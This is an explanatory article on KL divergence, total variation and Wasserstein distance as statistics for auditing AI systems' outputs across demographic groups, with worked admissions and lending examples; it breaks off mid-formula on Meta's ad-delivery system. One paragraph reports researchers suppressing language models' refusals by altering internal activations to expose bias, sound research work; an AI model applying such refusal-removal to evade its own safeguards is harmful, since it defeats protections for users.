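# Comparing AI outputs across demographic groups: KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance as audit statistics

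## How an audit compares outputs between groups

An AI system that scores loan applicants, screens job candidates, writes stories or draws faces can treat demographic groups differently without anyone intending it. To check for this, an auditor collects many outputs for each group, calculates how often each possible output occurs, and compares the results. A group's output distribution is the set of probabilities that the system gives each possible output for that group. A statistical distance measures the difference between two output distributions as a single number.

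Three such numbers are common in audits: KL divergence, total variation distance and the Wasserstein distance. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) traces total variation to Jordan in 1881 and KL divergence to Kullback and Leibler in 1951. The transport problem behind the Wasserstein distance goes back to Monge in 1781. All three are zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they differ in how they measure how far apart two distributions are. Auditors mostly want to know how far apart the groups are, because two samples of real outputs almost never match exactly.

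### Two kinds of audit

In a group-conditioned audit, the auditor compares the outputs each group receives. These may be credit scores or hiring decisions for real applicants, grouped by sex or race. With a language model, the auditor has more control and can write two prompts that differ only in a name or pronoun, then compare the probabilities of the next word or the wording of whole replies.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compares stories that language models wrote about male characters with stories they wrote about female characters, measuring how far the adjectives diverge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was typically larger in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Qwen-3-8B, it was about the same in both groups of languages. Results like these depend on what counts as one outcome. If an auditor leaves the gender endings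 on Spanish adjectives, *alto* and *alta*, the masculine and feminine forms of "tall", count as different adjectives, and the distance increases because of grammar alone.

A representation audit instead uses prompts that name no group and checks which groups appear in the outputs. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked eight image models for a photorealistic portrait of a person, kept 1,000 faces from each, and had a classifier label every face by gender, race and age. They compared each group's share with United Nations figures for the world population. Three of the models drew White faces more than 80 percent of the time, although White people make up about 11 percent of the world population. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audits 3,200 images that two commercial generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, produced from four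 neutral prompts. It finds that different systems can be skewed in opposite directions.

A representation audit compares outputs with a reference distribution, such as world population shares. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) uses equal shares instead. Its target for professional headshots gives each of 16 combinations of gender, age and race 6.25 percent of the pictures. A generator could meet that target exactly while showing White people in a quarter of its pictures, more than twice their share of the world population. Measuring the distance to a reference can't establish which of these two references is right. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) treats the reference as a declared choice. Somebody states a target first and the audit then measures how closely the images match it, so readers can at least dispute the choice of target.

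Some studies mix the two designs. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tests nine language models by placing a gender-stereotyped concept in a sentence about a person and asking for the person's likely gender. When a female-associated concept merely appeared in the scene, the share of female answers rose from 14.2 percent under a control prompt to 34.8 percent. As in a representation audit, the groups appear in the outputs, but the reference distribution is the models' own answers to the control prompt. Wei and colleagues did the same when they asked for angry, sad or happy faces and compared each set with the faces the model drew when they specified no emotion.

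In any design, the auditor has to choose the list of outcomes before computing a distance, and the distance can't measure differences that the list leaves out. FLUX, one of the image models that Wei and colleagues tested, generated 36 percent female faces and 8.8 percent Black faces. Only 1.9 percent of its faces were of Black women and girls under 40, compared with about 5.3 percent expected from world population shares. An auditor who checked gender and race separately would miss that gap. Wei and colleagues also merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one category because the classifier could not tell them apart reliably. This was sensible, but it means the distance would not change if a model replaced every Indian face with a Latino one.

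### Rates, averages and whole distributions

The simplest comparison uses a single outcome. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. New York City's consumer and worker protection department requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to calculate both for each sex and race or ethnicity category (DCWP, 2023). For tools that give scores, AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* allows a ratio of scoring rates instead.

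The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978. According to the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference between groups can still count as adverse impact when it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not when it is based on small numbers.

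The rule's legal standing has weakened during 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional, in part because they allow for liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that the agency would take final action in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. New York's ratio rests on a separate city law, and any auditor can still use the arithmetic whatever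 happens to the federal rule.

A selection rate records only the share of a group that scores above a threshold, and the threshold can change. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives to the original measure of demographic parity, which is the gap between two groups' selection rates at one threshold. A relaxed version measures the gap between the groups' average scores, and the strong version requires their whole score distributions to be similar. Below, demographic parity has the strong meaning that every group has the same output distribution.

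An audit that compares only average scores, or selection rates at a single pass mark, can miss large differences between groups. Suppose half of one group scores 40 and half scores 60, while half of another group scores 20 and half scores 80. Both groups average 50, and with a pass mark of 50, half of each group passes. But with a pass mark of 30, everyone in the first group passes and only half of the second does. With a pass mark of 70, nobody in the first group passes, while half of the second still does.

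Insurance prices can also have equal averages across groups but different distributions. In the French motor insurance data that Charpentier and colleagues use, the predicted chance of a claim is 8.94 percent for men and 8.20 percent for women, against 8.67 percent overall. An insurer could make the average premiums match by raising every woman's premium by nearly 6 percent and lowering every man's by 3 percent. Charpentier and colleagues call equal averages weak demographic parity. They consider this adjustment too simplistic because multiplying every price in a group by the same constant does not address other differences between the two distributions.

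Wei and colleagues write that demographic parity does not apply to generative systems. That is right for portraits generated from a neutral prompt, since there is no recipient whose group could matter, but it seems too broad as a claim about generative systems in general. A language model that writes one set of stories about women and another about men has two output distributions, and an audit can check whether they are the same.

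### The measures on one set of figures

*Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)*, a help page for Amazon's bias-checking software, gives the example of a college that rejects 40 percent of the applicants in one group, waitlists 40 percent and accepts 20 percent. In the other group, it rejects 20 percent, waitlists 10 percent and accepts 70 percent. Below, the groups are A and B, and their distributions are P and Q.

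The impact ratio for group A is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, far below four-fifths. If the auditor also counts a place on the waitlist as a success, the ratio becomes 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75, which narrowly fails. So even with only three outcomes, an auditor who compares a single rate must decide which outcomes count as success. The distances below use all three outcomes.

KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

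KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. KL divergence is large when outcomes that are common in one group are many times rarer in the other. The table gives each outcome's contribution to the sum.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Gap | KL term, A against B | KL term, B against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
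| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.277 | −0.139 |
| Waitlisted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.555 | −0.139 |
| Accepted | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.251 | 0.877 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.581 | 0.600 |

The terms in the last column differ from their stated sum by 0.001 because of rounding. KL(P||Q) is 0.581 nats and KL(Q||P) is 0.600, so the order of the groups matters, though only slightly here. The sum is never negative, although single terms can be. With group A first, the waitlist term is the largest because A's applicants are four times as likely as B's to be waitlisted. The acceptance gap is larger in percentage points, but its term is negative. With group B first, the acceptance term is larger than the total. If group B had no waitlisted applicants, KL(P||Q) would be infinite.

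Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For the admissions figures, the total variation distance is half of 1.00, or 0.5. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, where an event can be one outcome or several. Here that event is acceptance, at 20 percent against 70. AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* interprets the measure as how many of one group's outcomes would have to change to match the other's, which here is half of group A's decisions. The worked formula on that page subtracts counts of applicants, but an auditor should subtract shares, or a group will look different merely because it is bigger. For comparison, seven of the eight image models in Wei and colleagues' audit were between 0.23 and 0.74 from the world population on race, and the eighth was further away.

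The Wasserstein distance needs one more ingredient, a ground distance d(x, y) that fixes how far apart any two single outcomes are. Picture P as piles of earth, one pile per outcome, and Q as the piles the auditor wants to end up with. A transport plan π lists how much probability, π(x, y), goes from outcome x to outcome y. The amounts leaving x, including what stays put, must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at y must add up to Q(y). W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

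W1(P, Q) = the minimum, over all plans π, of Σ π(x, y) · d(x, y)

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If rejected, waitlisted and accepted lie one step apart in that order, the shortest way to do this for group A is to move 0.3 from waitlisted to accepted, which is one step, and 0.2 from rejected to accepted, which is two. The distance is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 steps.

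When outcomes are ordered and one step apart, auditors can calculate the Wasserstein distance by adding the gaps between the two groups' cumulative shares. In group A, 0.4 of applicants are rejected and 0.8 are either rejected or waitlisted. In group B, those shares are 0.2 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.7.

If rejection counts as 0, the waitlist as 1 and acceptance as 2, group A averages 0.8 and group B averages 1.5. The gap of 0.7 equals the Wasserstein distance (W1) because turning A's distribution into B's only moves probability upward. But in the invented example with four test scores, half the probability moves up 20 points and half moves down 20 points, so the averages are equal while W1 is 20 points.

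Jensen-Shannon divergence is a relative of KL divergence that many auditors report beside it or in its place. It measures how far each group lies, in KL terms, from the midpoint of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P||M) + ½ · KL(Q||M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

The midpoint of the two groups' admissions figures is 30 percent rejected, 25 percent waitlisted and 45 percent accepted. The KL divergence from this midpoint is 0.141 nats for group A and 0.137 for group B, and the average of the two, 0.139, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure is the same whichever group comes first, is always finite, and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. Wei and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, which is correct for logarithms to base 2, and on that scale the admissions figure is 0.200. Figures from two published audits are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same base.

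### Total variation as a Wasserstein distance

Total variation is a special case of the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the auditor treats a waitlist place as no closer to acceptance than a rejection is, and sets the ground distance to 1 between any two different outcomes and 0 between an outcome and itself. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest amount of probability that must move to turn one group's distribution of outcomes into the other's, which equals the total variation between them.

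The cheapest plan leaves as much as possible where it is. At each outcome x, the amount that can stay is the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). For the admissions figures that is 0.2 at rejected, 0.1 at waitlisted and 0.2 at accepted, 0.5 in all, so 0.5 has to move. In general:

amount moved = 1 − Σ min( P(x), Q(x) ) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = TV(P, Q)

The middle step holds because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, and each distribution sums to 1. Charpentier and colleagues state the result in terms of pairs. If we match each applicant in group A with one in group B so that as many pairs as possible get the same decision, total variation is the share of pairs that still get different decisions.

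Choosing between total variation and Wasserstein distance means choosing a ground distance, which sets how bad each difference between outcomes is. Total variation uses one that treats all differences as equally bad. KL divergence is an average of log ratios of probabilities, and no ground distance makes the Wasserstein distance equal to it.

### Where their advocates part

Every measure shows a substantial gap in the admissions figures, so it would hardly matter which one an auditor reported. The choice matters more with other data. If one group gets an outcome 1 percent of the time and another gets it 2 percent of the time, the second group's rate is double the first's but only one percentage point higher. Those who favour the Wasserstein distance object that both comparisons ignore how close the outcomes are to each other, since a score of 61 is nearly the same as a score of 60 and a score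 of 80 is not.

KL divergence can be infinite when one group never receives an outcome that the other group does, which may be a warranted warning or just a nuisance. The measures also react differently when a group is small and its observed shares are mostly noise. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a large distance, by any measure, is evidence that a system treated someone unfairly.

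## The case for KL divergence

Kullback and Leibler introduced their measure for the statistical problem of discrimination, which means using samples to tell two populations apart. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* gives "information for discrimination" as one of the measure's names. The case for using it in audits is that it was designed for this problem and that its logarithms let an auditor split one total into parts. A further argument, that KL divergence responds to ratios as discrimination rules do, is weaker than it looks.

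### How fast outputs reveal the group

Suppose an observer sees a college's decisions one at a time, all for applicants from the same group, but doesn't know which group. As before, the college rejects 40 percent of group A, waitlists 40 percent and accepts 20 percent. For group B, it rejects 20 percent, waitlists 10 percent and accepts 70 percent.

The best strategy is to keep a running score of log ratios. Each rejection adds ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69, in favour of group A. Each waitlist place adds ln(0.40/0.10), or 1.39, and each acceptance subtracts 1.25. If the group is A, the score rises by an average of 0.581 per decision, which is KL(P||Q). After ten decisions the average score is 5.8, and at that score the decisions are about 330 times as probable under A's distribution as under B's.

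Stein's lemma turns this into a statement about errors. The observer can mistake A for B or B for A. Fix a limit on the chance of mistaking A for B, say 5 percent, and let βₙ be the smallest achievable chance of mistaking B for A after n decisions. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, state the lemma as follows, up to a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n:

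ln βₙ ≈ −n · KL(P||Q)

KL divergence is therefore a rate of evidence per output. If one system has a KL divergence of 0.2 and another has 0.02, an observer needs roughly ten times as many outputs from the second to be equally sure. The order of the groups also has a meaning, since KL(P||Q) governs the chance of mistaking B for A, while KL(Q||P), here 0.600, governs the chance of mistaking A for B. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* points out that it often makes sense to treat the two errors differently, because one is usually much worse.

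The lemma applies to long runs of outputs and can be far off for short ones. In an example from Lungu and Kontoyiannis, one source gives a positive result 60 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, and an observer sees 50 results from one of them. Stein's formula gives about a one in a million chance of mistaking one source for the other. If the observer accepts a 1.6 percent chance of the opposite mistake, the true minimum is about one in a thousand. If the observer accepts only a 0.006 percent chance, it is nearly one in ten. So KL divergence can rank systems by how distinguishable their groups are, but an auditor shouldn't use it to calculate the error rate of a test on 50 outputs.

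KL divergence is one of several measures of evidence. When the observer must keep both error probabilities below the same small limit, the number of outputs needed depends on the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two sets of probabilities.

An auditor already knows which group received which outputs, so nobody needs to run the observer's test. The test is useful because it gives "0.581 nats" a concrete meaning. An observer can also identify a group from harmless differences in wording, so being able to tell the groups apart doesn't show that the difference is harmful.

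### Adding up over attributes and words

The chain rule splits the KL divergence of two attributes taken together into a part for one attribute and a part for the other given the first:

KL(P(x,y) || Q(x,y)) = KL(P(x) || Q(x)) + Σ P(x) · KL(P(y|x) || Q(y|x))

The term before the sum is the marginal part, and the sum is the conditional part, with each value of x weighted by its probability under P. The rule holds because a joint probability is the product P(x) · P(y|x), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

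Suppose half of an image generator's portraits show White men, 10 percent show Black men, 20 percent show White women and 20 percent show Black women. The auditor's reference gives each combination 25 percent. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.166 nats. Men make up 60 percent of the portraits instead of half, which contributes 0.020. Five in six of the men are White, which contributes 0.146. The women are evenly split by race and contribute nothing. Nearly nine-tenths of the divergence therefore comes from the racial imbalance among the men, so correcting only the share of women would leave most of it in place.

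The order of the attributes changes the split but not the total. If the auditor starts with race, about half of the total, 0.082, is assigned to race alone and the rest to gender within each race. If the auditor starts with gender, the amount assigned to race is 0.146. Both figures are correct, so an auditor should state the order used.

Total variation has no such identity. For the same portraits, the overall total variation is 0.25, but the marginal part (0.10) and the average conditional part (0.20) add up to 0.30.

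The chain rule is most useful for text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The KL divergence between the replies two groups receive is therefore a sum over positions in the reply. At each position, the auditor computes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions and averages it over openings the model wrote for group A.

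With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token replies, too many for an auditor to estimate the probability of each by counting. An auditor who can read the model's next-token probabilities can instead generate a few hundred replies, calculate the exact KL divergence at every position and add up the results. Commercial services often withhold the full list of probabilities, so the method suits open models better.

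Each token adds zero or more to the KL divergence, so the total grows with length. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 5 nats over 500. An auditor comparing models that write at different lengths should also report the divergence per token.

In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, an influential early audit, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) calculated one step of this sum. They swapped the gendered words in the opening of a sentence about a man, then used both KL divergence and Hellinger distance to measure how much the next-word distribution of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, changed. Earlier tests of word associations had mostly relied on fixed lists, such as occupations, whereas this one covered the whole vocabulary and gave likelier words more weight. To get beyond simple templates like "The woman worked as", they searched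 948,573 sentences from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit and television dialogue, and kept 16,338 openings that mentioned gender or religion.

To judge whole sentences, Liang and colleagues let GPT-2 finish each one and had a classifier score how favourably it described the person. Comparing these scores shows whether the model describes one group less favourably. They did not add up the next-word divergences using the chain rule, which would have measured how much the wording differs.

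Liang and colleagues also wanted to keep some associations. In a sentence about someone performing surgery, the word "surgery" should make "doctor" likely, whatever the person's gender. Making every word equally likely would bring the divergence between male and female openings to zero, but the model would be useless. They therefore also measured the KL divergence between the edited model and the original to check how much the editing had changed its predictions. The unedited GPT-2 predicted text best and was the least fair.

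### Which subgroups contribute

The chain rule can also split a divergence by subgroup. For any subgroup C, such as applicants over 50, the total divergence between two sets of records is the sum of three parts: one for the difference in C's share of the records, the divergence within C multiplied by C's share, and the divergence among everyone else multiplied by their share.

When each record has many features, most combinations of features occur once or never, so the auditor has to estimate the divergence with a model. The model's overall estimate may be reasonable even when its estimates for subgroups are wrong. *KL Divergence Estimation with Multi-group Attribution* (Gopalan, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions that an estimate should satisfy for every subgroup on a list, including subgroups that overlap. In the paper's example, a medical researcher compares patients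 from two outbreaks of a disease and wants to know which age brackets account for the change.

The usual approach is to learn a weight for each record to estimate the ratio P(x)/Q(x). Multiplying Q by these weights gives a model distribution, W, that should resemble P. Ideally, W would give every subgroup the same share as P does, and within each subgroup it would have the same divergence from Q as P does. Gopalan and colleagues show that no method can guarantee this with a realistic number of samples. The number required rises with the number of possible records, which can grow exponentially with the number of features.

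They ask for a weaker condition in place of the equal divergences. Writing P_C for the distribution P within subgroup C, and likewise for the others, it is:

KL(P_C || Q_C) = KL(P_C || W_C) + KL(W_C || Q_C)

The last term is the estimate. Since KL divergence is never negative, the true divergence for each subgroup on the list, such as older applicants, is at least as large as the estimate. W must also be at least as close to P as Q was.

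Several popular methods fail this condition. Gopalan and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample, restated here in terms of loans. Last year half of the applicants were women, and a lender approved half of each sex. This year the lender still approves half of the women but approves every man, so the overall approval rate is 75 percent. A method that matches only the share of women and the overall approval rate will model both sexes as having a 75 percent approval rate. It gives a divergence of 0.131 nats for each sex, but the true figure is 0 for women, whose approval rate did not change, and 0.693 for men.

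Sorting the records into cells fixes this if every subgroup on the list makes up nearly the same share of each cell in both years. Each cell then gets a single weight. In the loan example, the cells could be women, approved men and refused men, with weights of 1, 2 and 0, and both estimates would be correct.

On harder data, the estimates were better than those of rival methods but still well below the true divergence. In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues generated 15 clusters of points, shifted each slightly, and drew 30,000 samples each from the original and shifted versions. The true divergence was 9.02 bits. Their method estimated 5.92 bits with random forests, while the main rival, log-linear KLIEP, estimated 2.23. The other experiment used images of handwritten digits, so neither tested the method on demographic groups.

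This kind of estimate is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out, because a large figure for a subgroup is credible, but a small one could mean that the method missed most of the divergence. Plug-in estimates, by contrast, tend to be too high. The guarantee is also weaker for smaller subgroups, because the permitted error is divided by the subgroup's share of the records. The permitted error is 50 times as large for a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of the data as for one that makes up half.

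### Which outcomes drive the figure

KL divergence can also be broken down by outcome, because it is a sum with one term for each outcome. AWS's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)*, which covers the bias-checking tool SageMaker Clarify, gives a simple example in which a lender approves 80 percent of one group of applicants and 30 percent of another.

Approvals contribute 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.3), which is 0.785 nats. Refusals contribute 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.7), which is −0.251, so the KL divergence is 0.53.

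The approval term is positive because approvals are more common in the first group, and the refusal term is negative because refusals are less common there. The raw terms are awkward as a breakdown because an auditor can't say that approvals account for 147 percent of the divergence.

Adding Q(x) − P(x) to the term for each outcome x fixes this. The additions sum to zero, so the total stays the same, and no adjusted term can be negative. For the college's decisions, with group A first, the adjusted terms are 0.077 for rejections, 0.255 for waitlist places and 0.249 for acceptances. Acceptances therefore contribute about as much to the divergence as the waitlist, though the raw terms made the waitlist look like the main source. Total variation also splits by outcome, into the gaps between the groups' shares. Acceptances account for half of that total and the waitlist for 30 percent. KL divergence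 gives the waitlist more weight because the groups' shares differ by a larger ratio there, four to one.

Clarify's figure describes a lender's records, not necessarily a model's predictions. AWS lists KL divergence among the checks to run on data before training, and has separate measures for predictions, such as the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions. An auditor can apply the KL formula to predictions just as well, but new users will have to do so without Clarify, which Amazon closed to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes the bias metrics as published formulas that users can reproduce with standard Python libraries.

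Some audits of language models compare the probability of a single outcome and leave out the other terms of the KL sum, which can produce contradictions. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave both "are good at math" and "are bad at math" a higher probability after "Girls" than after "Boys". Depending on the model and language, 17 to 30 percent of the stereotypes they tested showed this kind of contradiction.

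They solve this by treating the two opposite phrases as the only outcomes and rescaling their scores to sum to one for each group. With Llama's scores, "good at math" then gets 53 percent for boys and 49 percent for girls, a slight association with boys. They summarise such differences by averaging each group's KL divergence from the pooled distribution. With two groups, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

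The resulting numbers are so small that a reader used to percentages could easily dismiss a difference that matters to thousands of applicants. A split of 45 against 55 percent gives 0.007 bits, and the Llama example gives about 0.001. For small gaps, KL divergence shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

### Distance from equal shares

In a representation audit, the second distribution is a reference. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models which of ten groups best fitted a description. The descriptions were flattering ("a promotable employee"), damning ("a healthcare scammer") or neutral ("a person who drinks water"). Combining 30 descriptions, 16 categories such as nationality and religion, and ten wordings of each question gave 4,800 queries. For each description and category, they measured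 the KL divergence of each model's choices from equal shares.

When the reference gives every group an equal share, the KL divergence is the logarithm of the number of groups minus the entropy of the model's choices (MIT lecture notes, 2024). Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out the choices are. For ten groups, the divergence ranges from 0, when the model chooses all of them equally often, to ln 10 (about 2.303), when it always chooses the same one. If the model divides its choices evenly between two groups, the divergence is ln 5 (about 1.609).

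Himelstein and colleagues also reported the demographic-parity difference, which is the difference in selection rate between the most and least frequently chosen groups. It doesn't account for the groups in between. For example, a model that chooses two groups half the time each has a gap of 0.5, and so does a model that chooses one group half the time and five others 10 percent of the time each, because both models never choose some groups. Their KL divergences are 1.609 and 0.805, respectively. I consider this a real advantage of KL divergence when there are many groups.

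The choice of measure affected the rankings. Among the Llama models, the smallest Llama 2 model came out fairest on the demographic-parity difference, but Llama 3 8B came out fairest on KL divergence. Among the Qwen models, Qwen2.5 7B came out fairest on both measures.

Models often refuse to answer such questions, and Llama 2 13B refused more than 82 percent of the time. Himelstein and colleagues got these figures by altering the models' internal activity to suppress refusals. They argue that this reveals preferences the models already had, and Llama 3.1 8B's scores on another bias test changed little when it was altered. Even so, the figures don't describe what users normally see, and an audit of the service as people use it would have to count refusal as an outcome.

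Other recent audits use the same idea but calculate the score differently. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) divides the divergence from equal shares by its maximum possible value, which gives a result between 0 and 1. Its average scores for the races that models associated with professions range from 0.148 for a version of Gemma 2 9B to 0.667 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) puts the desired distribution first and the model's second, then halves the sum because there are two genders. With that order, the result is infinite if the model never names one of the genders, whereas in the order that Himelstein and colleagues use, that gender adds zero. A score of 0.1 would therefore mean something different in each of these three audits.

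### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

KL divergence and the impact ratio are both built from ratios of probabilities, which suggests that an auditor could find the KL value that corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.8 and use it as a threshold. Ratios will probably stay relevant in employment law for a while. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain even if the federal guidelines disappeared.

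No single KL value corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.8. Each row below has an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, with the lower-rate group first in the KL formula. The last column gives the number of decisions needed for the average evidence about which group they came from to reach 1,000 to 1.

| Selection rates | KL divergence (nats) | Decisions for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% against 0.5% | 0.0001 | 64,000 |
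| 4% against 5% | 0.0011 | 6,100 |
| 40% against 50% | 0.0201 | 340 |
| 72% against 90% | 0.1276 | 54 |

Selection rates of 40 and 50 percent have the same impact ratio as rates of 4 and 5 percent, but the KL divergence is 18 times as large. KL divergence averages the log ratios over all applicants, and a highly selective employer rejects most applicants in both groups. A rejection is therefore almost no evidence of which group an applicant belongs to. When selection is rare, KL divergence at a fixed impact ratio is roughly proportional to the selection rate.

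A fixed threshold would therefore be too lenient for selective employers or too strict for others. Suppose an auditor sets it at 0.0201, the KL divergence of a 40 percent selection rate from a 50 percent rate. An employer that selects 5 percent of one group could then select as few as 1.3 percent of the other, an impact ratio of 0.26, without exceeding the threshold. If the auditor sets it at 0.0011 instead, an employer that selects half of one group would exceed it by selecting 47 percent of the other, an impact ratio of 0.94.

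KL divergence also doesn't depend on which outcome is desirable. If two groups have selection rates of 4 and 5 percent, those rates differ by a fifth, but the rejection rates, 96 and 95 percent, differ by about 1 percent. The four-fifths rule compares only the selection rates, while KL divergence includes both outcomes and would be the same if 4 and 5 percent were the rejection rates.

KL divergence can be defended here because it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which matters under the guidelines because they allow for differences based on small numbers. An employer with a 5 percent selection rate needs many more applicants than one with a 50 percent rate before the same impact ratio can be distinguished from chance, and the last column of the table reflects this. But the strength of the evidence doesn't measure the size of the disadvantage, so an auditor who has to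 apply the four-fifths rule should calculate the impact ratio itself.

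## The case for total variation distance

Total variation distance measures a difference in percentage points, which most readers of an audit already understand. It runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcomes in common, and it is the same whichever group comes first. The 2022 settlement in which Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads also uses this formula, and is probably the most important legal use of a statistical distance so far.

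### What a distance of 0.1 means

Suppose two groups of loan applicants receive credit scores, and the total variation distance between their score distributions is 0.1. The groups' approval rates can't differ by more than ten percentage points, whatever pass mark a lender chooses. The same limit holds for any other event, such as scoring between 600 and 650, including events the auditor didn't think to check.

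Total variation distance is the largest gap in probability between the two groups for any event. It equals the sum of the gaps over every outcome that is more common in the first group. The event made up of exactly those outcomes has this gap. Any other event leaves out some of those outcomes or includes ones that are more common in the second group, so its gap can't be larger.

The limit also covers later decisions based only on the output. If an employer applies the same hiring rule to every applicant's AI score, the groups' hiring rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their score distributions. An employer who also considers something else, such as applicants' addresses, could produce a larger gap.

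Total variation also determines how well someone could guess a person's group from a single output. Suppose an observer sees one output, knows both distributions, and knows that the two groups are equally likely. The best guess is whichever group receives that output more often. The chance of being right is:

½ · Σ max( P(x), Q(x) ) = (1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2

If both groups are equally likely, an observer who sees one outcome and guesses the group more likely to have produced it is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. This follows because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, so the larger probabilities add up to 1 + TV over all outcomes. For the college that accepts 20 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, the larger probabilities are 0.4 for rejection, 0.4 for the waitlist and 0.7 for acceptance. They add up to 1.5, so the observer is right 75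 percent of the time. A total variation distance of 0.1 gives 55 percent, slightly better than tossing a coin.

Total variation distance measures how well a single output distinguishes two groups, but it doesn't determine how fast the evidence builds up over several outputs. Suppose one system approves 50 percent of one group and 60 percent of another, while a second system approves none of one group and 10 percent of the other. Both have a total variation distance of 0.1. After 50 decisions about people from the same group, an observer would guess the group correctly about 76 percent of the time with the first system and more than 99 percent of the time with the second, where a single approval identifies the group. KL divergence is the better measure for an auditor who cares about long runs of outputs.

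Total variation is easier to use than KL divergence when an audit compares several groups with one reference distribution. If two groups are each within 0.05 of the reference in total variation, they are within 0.10 of each other. KL divergence gives no such bound, because two groups can each have a small divergence from the reference and an infinite divergence from each other.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

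Meta's algorithms determine which people in an advertiser's target audience see an ad on Facebook. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying*, describes a test in which researchers at Northeastern University and the civil rights group Upturn ran several job ads with identical targeting. The ad for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, and the ad for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. The total variation distance between the two audiences' sex distributions is 0.75.

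In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta over housing ads. According to the department's case summary, the complaint alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. The court approved a settlement within a week. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning of how widely a set of numbers is spread.

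The system compares who could have seen an ad with who did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time, so a group's eligible ratio is its share of the audience's total ad views, or impressions.

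Suppose an eligible audience contains 500 men who saw 60 ads each and 500 women who saw 40 each. Men account for 30,000 of the 50,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60 percent, even though they are half of the audience. Meta's target for a housing ad is therefore each group's usual share of advertising. If women use Facebook less, Meta aims to show them fewer housing ads too.

The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. The variance is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two ratios:

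Variance = ½ · Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

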